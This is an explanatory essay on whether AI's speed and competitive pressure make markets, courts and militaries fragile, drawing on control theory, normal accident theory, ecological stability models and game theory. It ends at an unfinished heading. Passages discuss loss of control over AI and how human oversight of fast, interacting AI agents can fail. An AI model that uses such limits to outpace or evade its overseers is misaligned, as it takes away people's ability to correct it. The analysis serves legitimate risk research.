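# Does AI speed up decisions and add complexity in ways that destabilise institutions?

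## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers software that recognises patterns, makes predictions, recommends, writes or acts in ways that otherwise take human judgment. Trading firms use it to place orders, armed forces to sort through possible targets, social media companies to choose what each user sees, and lawyers and scientists to draft documents. Much of the discussion of its dangers concerns a single system that goes wrong or a person who abuses one. Another worry is that if AI lets every competitor in a market, a war or a public argument observe and act faster, and optimise more of what they do, their interactions may become less stable even though each has better tools. The exchanges, courts, central banks and military commands that keep order may then fail at their work.

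The claim describes a causal chain with four steps. AI changes the speed of decisions, the intensity of competition and the range of things that people optimise. Those changes make the surrounding system more complex and more tightly connected. The system becomes more fragile as a result. Institutions then fail at their task. Each step could happen without the next, so the probability of the whole chain is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones happen, should give the whole chain about 24 per cent.

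### The four links

A decision cycle is the time from observing a change, through judging and deciding, to acting on it and seeing the result. For a motorist, it might run from seeing brake lights ahead to feeling the car slow down. Speeding up one step may not shorten the cycle. A company whose software drafts a budget in a minute must still wait for a board that meets once a month. The reach of optimisation is the range of activities that people steer with systems that maximise a measured target. A delivery firm extends this reach when it lets its route-planning software also set prices and drivers' breaks. A rival's shorter decision cycle can make an organisation's own too slow to compete, which is how speed races begin.

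Markets, armies and road traffic are socio-technical systems, in which people, organisations, rules and machines produce an outcome together. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of such a system affect each other in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see, as when two doctors each prescribe a safe medicine and the combination makes the patient ill. A system is tightly coupled when one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in, as with cars driving nose to tail on a motorway. Slack is spare time, capacity or money that lets a system absorb a shock, such as the empty road between two cars. Normal accident theory, a sociological account of disasters in complex technology, treats the combination of complexity and tight coupling as dangerous. Faster decisions need not cause either. A clinic that saves an hour a day with AI can use the hour for double-checking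 or fill it with more patients, which leaves no slack.

Actors can also become connected without dealing with each other. In correlated behaviour, many actors do the same thing at once because they share models, data or signals. For example, drivers will block a side street if their navigation apps all recommend it. Herding is correlated behaviour in which actors copy or react to each other, as tourists do when they choose the restaurant with the queue.

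Fragility is the tendency of a system to turn a small shock into a large loss of function. It differs from volatility, which is the size of the swings. An ice-cream stall whose takings collapse on rainy days and recover on sunny ones is volatile but may last for decades, while a café with steady takings is fragile if it depends on a single old oven. The distinction matters most for markets, where a price that jumps on real news may be a sign that the market is working. Complex and tightly coupled systems can also avoid fragility if they have built-in protection, such as an exchange's circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when it crosses a limit.

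An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that settles matters for others, such as the local court that decides whether a landlord must return a deposit. Institutions often change without failing, as when the court moves its hearings online and rewrites its forms. The court has failed if tenants can no longer get a timely ruling that both sides can rely on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell change from failure. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it arranges goals in levels. A traveller who misses a flight and books another has lost control of the lower goal, catching that flight, but kept control of the higher one, the holiday. Similarly, a court can give up a procedure to keep serving its purpose.

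Chin and colleagues also describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails when indicators lag behind events, deciding fails when too many urgent options cause paralysis, and intervening fails when the action comes at the wrong time. An institution whose work arrives faster than its designers expected could fail at any of these steps. The definition sets no threshold for reliability, so anyone who applies it has to choose a standard in advance, such as the share of cases that a court decides within six months. An institution can also miss its standard for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a government budget cut.

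### Why the risk is structural

The idea that a technology can do harm while working properly is much older than AI. Its best-known application to AI is *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article that Zwetsloot and Dafoe published in February 2019. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the damage. They called for adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions and the incentives they face.

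Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables required governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and according to a prominent account of the war's origins, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed, and their effect did not depend on anyone misusing them. To identify such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would have been about the same if one person had behaved differently, as they think it would in many situations. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

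AI and the structure around it influence each other. AI could alter the structure, for instance by helping a state to track another state's missiles and submarines. A government that fears losing its ability to strike back has a reason to escalate by striking early. (Escalation is a step by one side that intensifies or widens a conflict, as when a neighbour answers a noise complaint with a lawyer's letter.) The resulting war might involve no AI in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. The structure also shapes the AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when their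 unit's survival within the company was in doubt.

More recent authors tend to speak of systemic risk, a term from finance for the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one member of it. A bakery closing is the failure of one member, whereas a card network failure stops every shop in town from taking card payments. "Structural" describes where a danger comes from and "systemic" describes how far the damage extends, so a risk can be either or both. In a typical current formulation, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that systemic risks arise from collective dynamics and "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". They list competitive pressure separately, as an amplifier that makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

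Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explain why testing each system by itself cannot rule out such risks. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that cannot be deduced from its individual components, because it arises through their interaction. Good behaviour by every component therefore does not guarantee a good result, and the result has to be judged against the purpose of the socio-technical system as a whole. They also distinguish sudden harm, such as a blackout in an AI-run electricity grid, from slow erosion, such as polarisation on social media. Slow erosion is much harder to attribute to a cause. Chin and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their definition of control, under which people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

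### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most developed opposing position is set out by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, because there are limits to how fast a new method can become a product, people can learn to use it, and organisations and laws can change around it.

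Their evidence is strongest for decisions with serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Organisations have good reason for caution. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. For ordinary work, they cite a survey in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, though this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The 2024 figure doesn't show how much people use AI two years later, but having access to a tool is still different from depending on it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which they also wrote, says that AI's impacts would be gradual even if its capabilities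 kept advancing rapidly. A record score on a test of AI ability is therefore not evidence against their thesis, though they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the chain breaks early in most places, since institutions get years to prepare. It can also break later. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. Defenders can use AI to find the weak points in their own software before attackers do. Companies that move faster also do not always do better. Waymo, the self-driving company with a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe this was partly because of its safety record.

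Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat Uber as a case of competitive pressure causing a death, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a case of the market punishing a firm that gave in to that pressure. The two readings are compatible, because the punishment came after the death. The positions differ on whether correction usually follows a loss that the system can survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede a lot. They leave military AI out of their essay as a separate concern. They describe social media as a case in which firms raced, regulators were slow and researchers still cannot agree on the harm. They write in the *Guide* that competition in law and science is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed arms races with little value for society. They add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can skip slow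 organisational adoption, that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that the US government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires.

Other critics reject the position more broadly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its theses, beginning with the claim that AI will spread slowly, and the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not prove continuity with earlier technologies. For institutions, the average speed of adoption matters less than either side's rhetoric suggests. The relevant comparison is between how fast AI spreads in a sector and how fast its governing bodies can adapt, and the result may differ between a stock exchange and a hospital.

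### What would count as evidence

A test of the claim should compare an institution that uses AI with the same institution without it, keeping the same workload, budget and ordinary computers. An ideal institution is the wrong comparison, because human traders panic and human commanders misread each other even without AI. A simple before-and-after comparison is weak because laws, budgets and public moods change in the meantime. Better designs compare similar institutions that adopted AI at different times, run an experiment with and without AI, or deliberately slow a system down and observe the effects.

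| Link | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes speed, competition and reach | The whole decision cycle shortens, or firms adopt AI because their rivals did | One step speeds up and the queue moves to the next |
| Complexity and coupling rise | Failures spread before anyone can step in; operators cannot explain how | Operators keep or add slack, and can still isolate a faulty part |
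| The system becomes more fragile | The same small shock does more damage, or lasting damage, compared with the case without AI | Swings grow but function returns as quickly as before |
| Institutions fail at their task | The body misses a standard that it used to meet, and AI explains the decline | The body works differently and still meets the standard |

Collections of failures are not enough to fill in this table. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, draws on news reports, and journalists have little reason to report the thousands of days when nothing happens. A long period without failures doesn't show that a system is stable either, because a system that collapses once in thirty years looks sound for the other twenty-nine. Near misses and recovery times can therefore be more informative than a count of disasters.

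The evidence also spans three generations of technology. The oldest is fixed trading algorithms, which follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, such as selling when a price falls below a set level. Many are used for high-frequency trading, which profits from reacting in milliseconds or less, for example by buying a share on one exchange before its price catches up with a rise on another. The second is learning algorithms, which derive their behaviour from data. They choose the posts in a social media feed and power many decision-support systems, software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides, as a navigation app does for a driver. The newest is language-model agents, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that can take actions over several steps, such as placing orders or moving money. Given a one-line request, an agent might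 search for a flight, compare prices and pay.

Findings about one generation of automated systems apply to another only where the mechanism is the same. Fixed algorithms have the longest record and show what happens when machines react to each other faster than people can follow. That lesson only partly applies to language-model agents, which are far slower than high-frequency trading algorithms. But these agents can work in almost any office, and many run on the same few models, so correlated behaviour may matter more than speed. The record of fixed algorithms is a less direct guide to correlated behaviour among these agents.

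## Theory: why fast, tightly linked systems can become unstable

Three older bodies of theory explain how a system can become unstable even when every part works. Control engineers study corrections that arrive late, sociologists study accidents in complex industrial plants, and ecologists study how many links between species an ecosystem can have before it becomes unstable. Most of this work had nothing to do with AI, so its value here depends on whether its assumptions hold for institutions that use AI.

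### Corrections that arrive too late

Imagine a fault that feeds on itself, such as a wrong price that attracts more wrong orders, and an overseer who pushes it back. The size of the fault is x, and a negative x means an error in the opposite direction. The fault grows at rate a, so at 0.1 a minute it adds roughly a tenth of its size every minute. The overseer pushes back with strength k, in proportion to the fault as it stood τ minutes ago, because noticing, deciding and acting take time. The simplest equation for the speed at which the fault changes is

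dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Without a delay, the overseer succeeds whenever the strength of correction, k, exceeds the fault's growth rate, a. With a delay, too strong a correction also causes instability. The overseer keeps correcting after the fault has gone, which creates an error in the opposite direction, then corrects that error too late as well, so the swings grow. Something similar happens when a shower responds slowly and someone keeps turning the tap between freezing and scalding. A weaker correction can work with a longer delay, but it must still be stronger than the fault's growth.

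*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) calculates how much delay a correction can tolerate. If a fault grows at rate a and the strength of correction, k, is greater than a, the longest tolerable delay is arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). This limit rises as k falls towards a, but it always stays below 1/a, the time in which an uncorrected fault grows to about 2.7 times its size. If the delay is 1/a or longer, no strength of correction works.

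Suppose a fault grows at 0.1 a minute and the delay is 6 minutes. Then a·τ is 0.6, and the overseer can control the fault with a correction strength between 0.10 and about 0.20 a minute. If the fault's growth rate rises to 0.25 a minute while the delay stays at 6 minutes, a·τ is 1.5 and control is impossible. Cutting the delay to 3 minutes lowers a·τ to 0.75 and makes control possible again, with a correction strength between 0.25 and about 0.38 a minute.

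Stability therefore depends on how fast the overseer acts relative to how fast the fault grows. A court that takes a month is fast enough for a dispute that takes years to get worse. AI that speeds up trading or posting can raise the growth rate a, while AI that helps the overseer notice and decide sooner lowers the delay τ. If a rises and τ falls in the same proportion, stability stays the same. If τ falls by a greater proportion, AI makes the system more stable. An overseer can also reduce the growth rate directly, as a circuit breaker does by holding it near zero while people catch up.

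Overseers may not speed up as much as the systems they watch. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that effective human oversight is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, particularly when several interact. Emergency stops and rollbacks may not help if an agent has already done something irreversible. Making agents wait for approval also removes much of the autonomy that made them attractive.

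The main objection to the model is that its overseer doesn't predict how the fault will grow. An overseer who knows how fast the fault grows, and which corrections are already under way, can estimate how large the fault will be when the next correction takes effect and size the correction to match. Kunisch and Rodrigues use this kind of prediction to stabilise the systems they study. Prediction removes the hard limit at a·τ = 1, but it makes the overseer more dependent on accurate information.

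Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, quantify that dependence. In their model of a person balancing a stick on one palm, any controller amplifies measurement errors by a factor of at least e^(a·τ) in the worst case, where a is the rate at which the stick's lean grows and τ is the delay before the person responds. With a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is about 2.6 for a stick a metre and a half long. If the stick is a quarter as long, its lean grows twice as fast and the factor rises to about 6.7, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom. For the fault with a·τ = 1.5, the factor is about 4.5. A forecasting overseer could control it, but would need more accurate data than for a slower fault.

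Leong and Doyle also found that balancing a long stick while seeing only a low point on it is harder than balancing a shorter stick. By analogy, an institution that monitors a poor indicator could do worse than one facing a fault that develops faster.

The equation also leaves out that people adapt to being overseen. In the preprint *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, independent researcher Itkin (2026) simulated 240 agents who gain from breaking rules but risk punishment by an institution that sees their behaviour late. He ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as a "runaway" if the share of serious rule-breakers exceeded 40 per cent at any point in its second half. Agents who ignored the institution never produced a runaway. Agents who reacted only to the latest level of enforcement were perfectly stable without a delay, but produced runaways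 in 80 per cent of runs at a delay of four steps and 96 per cent at eight. Agents who learned from past punishment did better, producing runaways in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of twenty steps.

In Itkin's simulation, the danger came from reacting quickly to old signals, and learning partly protected against it. Abrupt enforcement made matters worse. With the delay fixed at fifteen steps, the share of runaways among learning agents rose from 16 to 64 per cent as the institution switched more sharply between tolerance and punishment. The percentages mean little outside the simulation, because they depend on how a runaway is defined and the learning agents are far simpler than a language model. With a stricter definition, the figure for the reactive agents at the longest delay drops to 64 per cent. Even the runaways were bounded swings, in which the average share of serious rule-breakers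 never went above 30 per cent.

Itkin's equations also lack the hard limit at a·τ = 1. Near the balance point, the gains from rule-breaking and the threat of punishment cancel out, so a gentler response always allows a longer delay without instability. The hard limit applies only to self-amplifying faults, and in practice few of those grow at a constant rate for long. A rumour runs out of people to reach, and a falling price eventually attracts buyers. The model behind the hard limit can therefore predict that a small fault will escape correction, but not how much damage it will do before it stops growing.

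### Accidents that nobody could follow

In the delay model, the overseer knows what the fault is, but the sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in which the operators did not. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) was partly a response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, while a lamp on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Both faults were minor, but together they made the correct action, leaving the emergency supply alone, look wrong.

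In normal accident theory, Perrow classifies systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions that are linear rather than complex follow a familiar sequence, and loose coupling leaves time to intervene.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Post offices, most manufacturing | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

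Problems in a university are often unexpected, but a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam that starts to give way leaves little time to respond, but engineers understand what is happening. In a nuclear plant, operators have to work out what is happening while the failure is already spreading. Perrow argued that serious accidents in systems like nuclear plants are "normal", meaning that nobody can eliminate them, however rare they are. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed some other disasters on serious failures of management and considered them avoidable.

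*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises the dilemma that decentralising an organisation loosens its coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. The paper also argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more normal accidents. Speed can also tighten coupling. An insurance office that pays claims by post has days to stop a mistaken payment. If software approves and pays claims within seconds, the office becomes more tightly coupled, unless it holds each payment for a day.

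Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded to Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that run hazardous technology and rarely have accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Launching and landing jets on a carrier's short, moving deck is about as complex and tightly coupled as work can be. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, reviews their findings. These high-reliability organisations look constantly for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to current operations. They practise improvising, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. Dietterich concludes that people and AI in high-risk work have to function together as a high-reliability organisation.

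Both theories are hard to refute, because a complex plant that has had no accident may only have been lucky so far, and an organisation counts as highly reliable until it fails. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has proposed moving beyond both. In her view, safety depends on how well the whole system controls its hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cites her work.

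For AI, the practical difference between Perrow and his critics is whether organisations can keep good habits under competition. These habits take time and staff, so they need slack. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare today's AI developers with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Normalization of deviance means that people come to accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no harm. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Their case rests on analogy and can't yet be checked against an AI disaster, since by their own account AI is in a "pre-disaster period".

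### How many links a network can bear

Perrow's categories aren't quantitative, so they don't show how much complexity is too much. In 1972, Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, found a way to calculate it. According to Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, the conventional view at the time was that complexity made ecosystems more stable.

May imagined S species whose populations are in balance. Each species alone would return to balance after a disturbance, at a rate that May set to 1. He then linked the species at random, with each effect equally likely to be positive or negative. C is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link. After a small disturbance, each species damps its own part of the disturbance, while the links spread it and may amplify it.

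The disturbance can be broken down into patterns that each grow or shrink at their own rate. These rates come from the eigenvalues of the matrix, or table, that lists the effect of every species on every other. If even one pattern grows, the system leaves its balance. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives the condition for avoiding this. In a large random system, the eigenvalues fill a disc with a radius of σ√(SC), and the self-damping pulls the centre of the disc to −1. Every pattern shrinks only if the whole disc lies below zero, so the system is stable if

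σ√(SC) < 1

The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel each other out. In a network of 100 members with σ = 0.3 and C = 0.10, about ten others affect each member. The left side is then 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, and the system is almost certainly stable. If C rises to 0.15 and each member still regulates itself equally well, about fifteen others affect each member. The left side is then 1.16, and the system is almost certainly unstable. The tipping point is about eleven others per member.

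AI could push a network towards this threshold by adding or strengthening links, for example if every shop's pricing software started to react to every other shop's prices. It could also pull the network back by helping each member regulate itself better. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), a paper that reuses May's title, writes the rate of self-regulation as d instead of fixing it at 1. The condition then becomes d > σ√(SC), so a larger network needs more self-regulation to be stable.

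The arrangement of the links matters too. May compared communities of twelve species with 15 per cent of the possible links. When the links were spread at random, practically none of the communities were stable. When the species formed three separate groups of four, with about the same number of links in total, 35 per cent were stable. Dividing a network into compartments can therefore help keep it stable, even if the parts within each compartment are densely linked.

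The main objection to May's result is that real networks are not random. The Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, points out that the result is difficult to reconcile with nature, where many species live together in complex webs. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) found that stability depends on the type of relationship. Links between predators and prey stabilise a network, while links between competitors, or between species that help each other, destabilise it. Predator–prey networks can be stable at any size if the two members of each pair affect each other strongly enough. However, imposing a realistic food web structure made stability less likely.

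May also assumed that all members respond to disturbances equally fast. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) dropped this assumption and found that differences in speed can keep a highly complex system stable. In the delay model a difference in speed is harmful, but that difference is between a fault and the one overseer who corrects it. Here, many members respond at different rates and there is no overseer. Whether uneven adoption of AI is harmful may therefore depend on who gets faster.

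Other critics question how widely any general rule applies. *Dynamic stability of complex networks* (2020) attributes the stability of real systems to patterns that arise from their structure and dynamics together. *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System* notes that May gave no proof, and that Cohen and Newman later showed his criterion can fail for some kinds of random system. *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) recommends fitting the random model to the particular system being studied, but warns that the results then apply only to that system and others like it. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) suggests using May's model more modestly, as a null model, or baseline for comparison, and treats his paper as something of a polemic. On this reading, May showed that complexity does not produce stability by itself, so a complex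 system that lasts must have some particular feature that keeps it stable.

May later worked with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England to apply the approach to banks. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) observes that the elaborate financial instruments developed before the 2008 crisis were meant to optimise individual institutions' returns at seemingly minimal risk, and that almost nobody considered their effect on the whole system. The paper explores such effects using deliberately simplified networks of banks, with ideas borrowed from food webs and the spread of infectious diseases.

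Physics Today's *Biology provides insights into recent banking crisis* describes a banking system that was both highly connected and homogeneous, with many banks doing the same things. Discover's *How Was the Financial Meltdown of 2008 Like a Collapsing Ecosystem?* compares such banks to nearly identical bean plants on a vast farm, all vulnerable to the same pest. Errors shared by different language models could make the offices that use them vulnerable in the same way. May's formula does not capture such correlated behaviour, because it assumes that positive and negative effects balance out on average, whereas here the effects all go in the same direction.

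Some specialists thought that Haldane and May had moved too quickly from ecology to policy. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical validation of any toy model before anyone based policies on it, and asked whether people would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more open to the approach but thought it essential to use what researchers already knew about the structure of banking networks. Both objections apply at least as strongly to using such models for AI, since researchers know less about which organisations depend on which AI models than about which banks lend to each other.

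### From equations to institutions

Theory can show that a route to instability exists and under what conditions, but not how often institutions meet those conditions or how large the losses would be. Those depend on growth rates, delays and link strengths, which have to be measured. Scenarios likewise show that an outcome is possible, not that it is common. For example, Darius and colleagues worked out how trading agents in an electricity grid could herd or collude without any agreement, and how welfare agencies' AI systems could end up scoring citizens without anyone having planned it.

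A loss of stability may be detectable without measuring all of these quantities. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 247 flights of a drone with propellers damaged in steps. At 10 per cent damage, the drone still flew almost normally, but its rotor speeds already showed the warning sign. At 15 per cent, the drone sometimes went out of control, and a measurement of the warning sign was higher than one from an undamaged drone about 76 per cent of the time.

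The warning sign showed that the drone had become less stable, but not how close it was to losing control. It also required readings from a healthy drone for comparison. A court could similarly measure how long it takes to clear its backlog after a small surge in cases, and compare that with its record from before it used AI. If that time kept rising while the workload and budget stayed the same, it would suggest that the court was becoming more fragile, even if it was still meeting its deadlines.

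## Theory: why competitors keep speeding up and optimising

The delay model shows how events can move faster than an overseer can respond, but it doesn't explain why traders or generals would speed events up if they all end up worse off. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is reckless or badly informed.

### The race for stale prices

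Most stock exchanges trade continuously. A trading firm posts a price at which it will sell a share, and the first order to accept that price gets the share. When news raises the value of the share, the posted price becomes stale, and the firm may briefly be offering a share worth $10.10 for $10.00. It sends a message to cancel the offer while its rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so whoever's message arrives first gets the full 10 cents, and a rival whose message arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing.

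*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models this contest. All the firms see the news at the same moment, so the profit comes only from being first. If ten equally fast firms compete and one of them has posted a price that the news makes stale, that firm cancels it in time only once in ten attempts. It covers its losses by offering slightly worse prices to everyone, including ordinary investors.

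An example with two firms shows why both would pay for speed. Suppose trading on stale prices earns 10 million dollars a year in total, firms of equal speed split this evenly, and a faster connection costs 3 million a year. Each cell gives firm A's yearly profit in millions of dollars, then firm B's.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A buys speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

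Firm A earns more by buying speed whatever firm B does. It earns 7 instead of 5 if B stays slow, and 2 instead of 0 if B buys speed too. The same is true for B, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both buy speed and earn 2 each, although each would earn 5 if both stayed slow.

When an even faster connection comes on the market, the two firms face the same choice again. The prize doesn't shrink as they speed up, because it depends on how often and how far prices jump. Other firms may also join the race. Three fast firms can spend a total of 9 million a year, share the 10 million prize and still make a small profit, but a fourth would push them all into loss. Investors pay for the race through worse prices. Measuring the prize in real markets requires trading records.

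Budish and his co-authors blame the rules of continuous trading for the race. They propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news broke in the last millisecond of the interval, about one time in a hundred. Firms competing for the same stale offer would also have to outbid each other, which would push the price to its new value and eliminate the profit.

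The model mainly shows waste rather than fragility. Budish, Cramton and Shim make the link to stability in a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. They expect firms to offer larger quantities under batch auctions, which suggests that sudden small crashes would become less likely. They add that continuous markets implicitly assume infinitely fast computers. These are inferences from the market's design, and the letter's wording on crashes is cautious.

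The race also depends on the first to arrive taking the whole prize. A shop that answers an email in two minutes instead of three gains little. But if two travel agencies use AI agents to book cheap hotel rooms the moment they appear, they face the same choice as the trading firms. Language-model agents take seconds where trading algorithms take microseconds, but the choice is the same because only the order of arrival matters.

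### Running before the others do

In a bank run, by contrast, leaving early pays only if enough other people leave. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) applies a standard model of such panics to investors who use AI. Each investor either stays or runs, which means selling or withdrawing money. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c and returns b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the resilience of the system. If θ is 0.3, for example, the system can survive losing 30 per cent of its investors.

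Nobody knows the system's resilience, θ, exactly or what the others will do. An undecided investor treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying is worth θb − c on average, which is zero when θ equals c/b. If c is 4 and b is 10, the threshold is 0.4, and well-informed investors run whenever resilience is below it. A system that could have survived the loss of three investors in ten therefore collapses when each investor fears that the others will run.

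Danielsson and Uthemann then add a difference in speed. AI investors always get out in time, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose p is 0.5 and all the investors are human. The threshold is then 0.2. It rises to 0.3 if half the investors are AI, and to 0.4 if all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.25 is therefore safe in the first case and collapses in the other two. People who fail to get out leave their money in the system, so their slowness helps protect it from collapse.

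On this argument, a higher threshold makes crises more frequent. Shared data can do the same. If AI systems rely heavily on the same public information, the same market conditions can lead to calm or panic, depending on what each investor expects of the others. A small piece of planted misinformation could then set off a run. More accurate private information doesn't change the threshold, but it makes crises more intense because hardly any investors stay when the system is unsound. Fewer run by mistake when it is sound. Crises also become faster, because the first to sell gets the best price and the last risks bankruptcy. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises that once took days or weeks could happen in minutes or hours.

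That last prediction doesn't come from the equation, in which everyone chooses once and no time passes. Speed enters the equation only as a better chance of getting out. The formula isn't specific to AI either, since a banking app that lets people withdraw money at midnight also raises the threshold. The model assumes that investors are perfectly rational, which isn't a safe assumption for today's language-model agents. It also only compares thresholds, so it can't predict how often real markets come close to them.

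Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will probably absorb small disturbances and reduce day-to-day volatility, but make extreme events more severe. A market could therefore look calmer for years while becoming more fragile.

### Striking first out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied a military version of this problem. He asked whether two rational opponents could be driven into a war that neither wanted. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), he imagines going downstairs with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other, fearing the same thing, is about to shoot.

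In Schelling's model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, but there is a probability P that the other side will attack anyway, through madness or by mistake. The expected payoff is then 0.5(1 − P) for attacking and (1 − P) − 0.5P for waiting, so attacking is better once P exceeds 0.5. Both sides can work this out, so both attack.

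The limit depends on how much a surprise attack achieves. If a successful surprise attack gives the attacker a gain of h and the victim an equal loss, peace is stable only while P stays below 1 − h. A technology that raised h from 0.5 to 0.9, perhaps by finding an opponent's hidden missiles, would lower the limit from 50 to 10 per cent. Peace could then become unstable even if both sides trusted each other as much as before.

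Schelling asked whether fear would build up gradually as each side worried about the other's worries. It doesn't if the players are rational and know the basic risks. Either the limit is passed and both attack, or the mutual suspicion adds nothing. Fear does build up gradually once he adds imperfect warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, and a false alarm can start a war. So when one side makes its system more sensitive, the other has more to fear and may do the same.

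A simplified calculation shows how this can escalate. Suppose each side starts with a 1 per cent risk of attacking by mistake, and adds s percentage points for every point of risk on the other side. Both risks then settle at 1/(1 − s) per cent, which is 2 per cent if s is 0.5 and 10 per cent if s is 0.9. If s is 1 or more, the risks keep rising until war is certain. Schelling's own equations are more complicated but have a similar condition for stability, which is that the product of the two sides' responses must be less than 1.

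These panics and the trading race need different policies. A frightened investor or general does best by waiting if the others wait, so credible reassurance can be enough. Stopping a trading firm from buying speed would take an enforceable rule, because the firm gains from it even if it is certain that its rival won't do the same.

### Optimising the wrong thing

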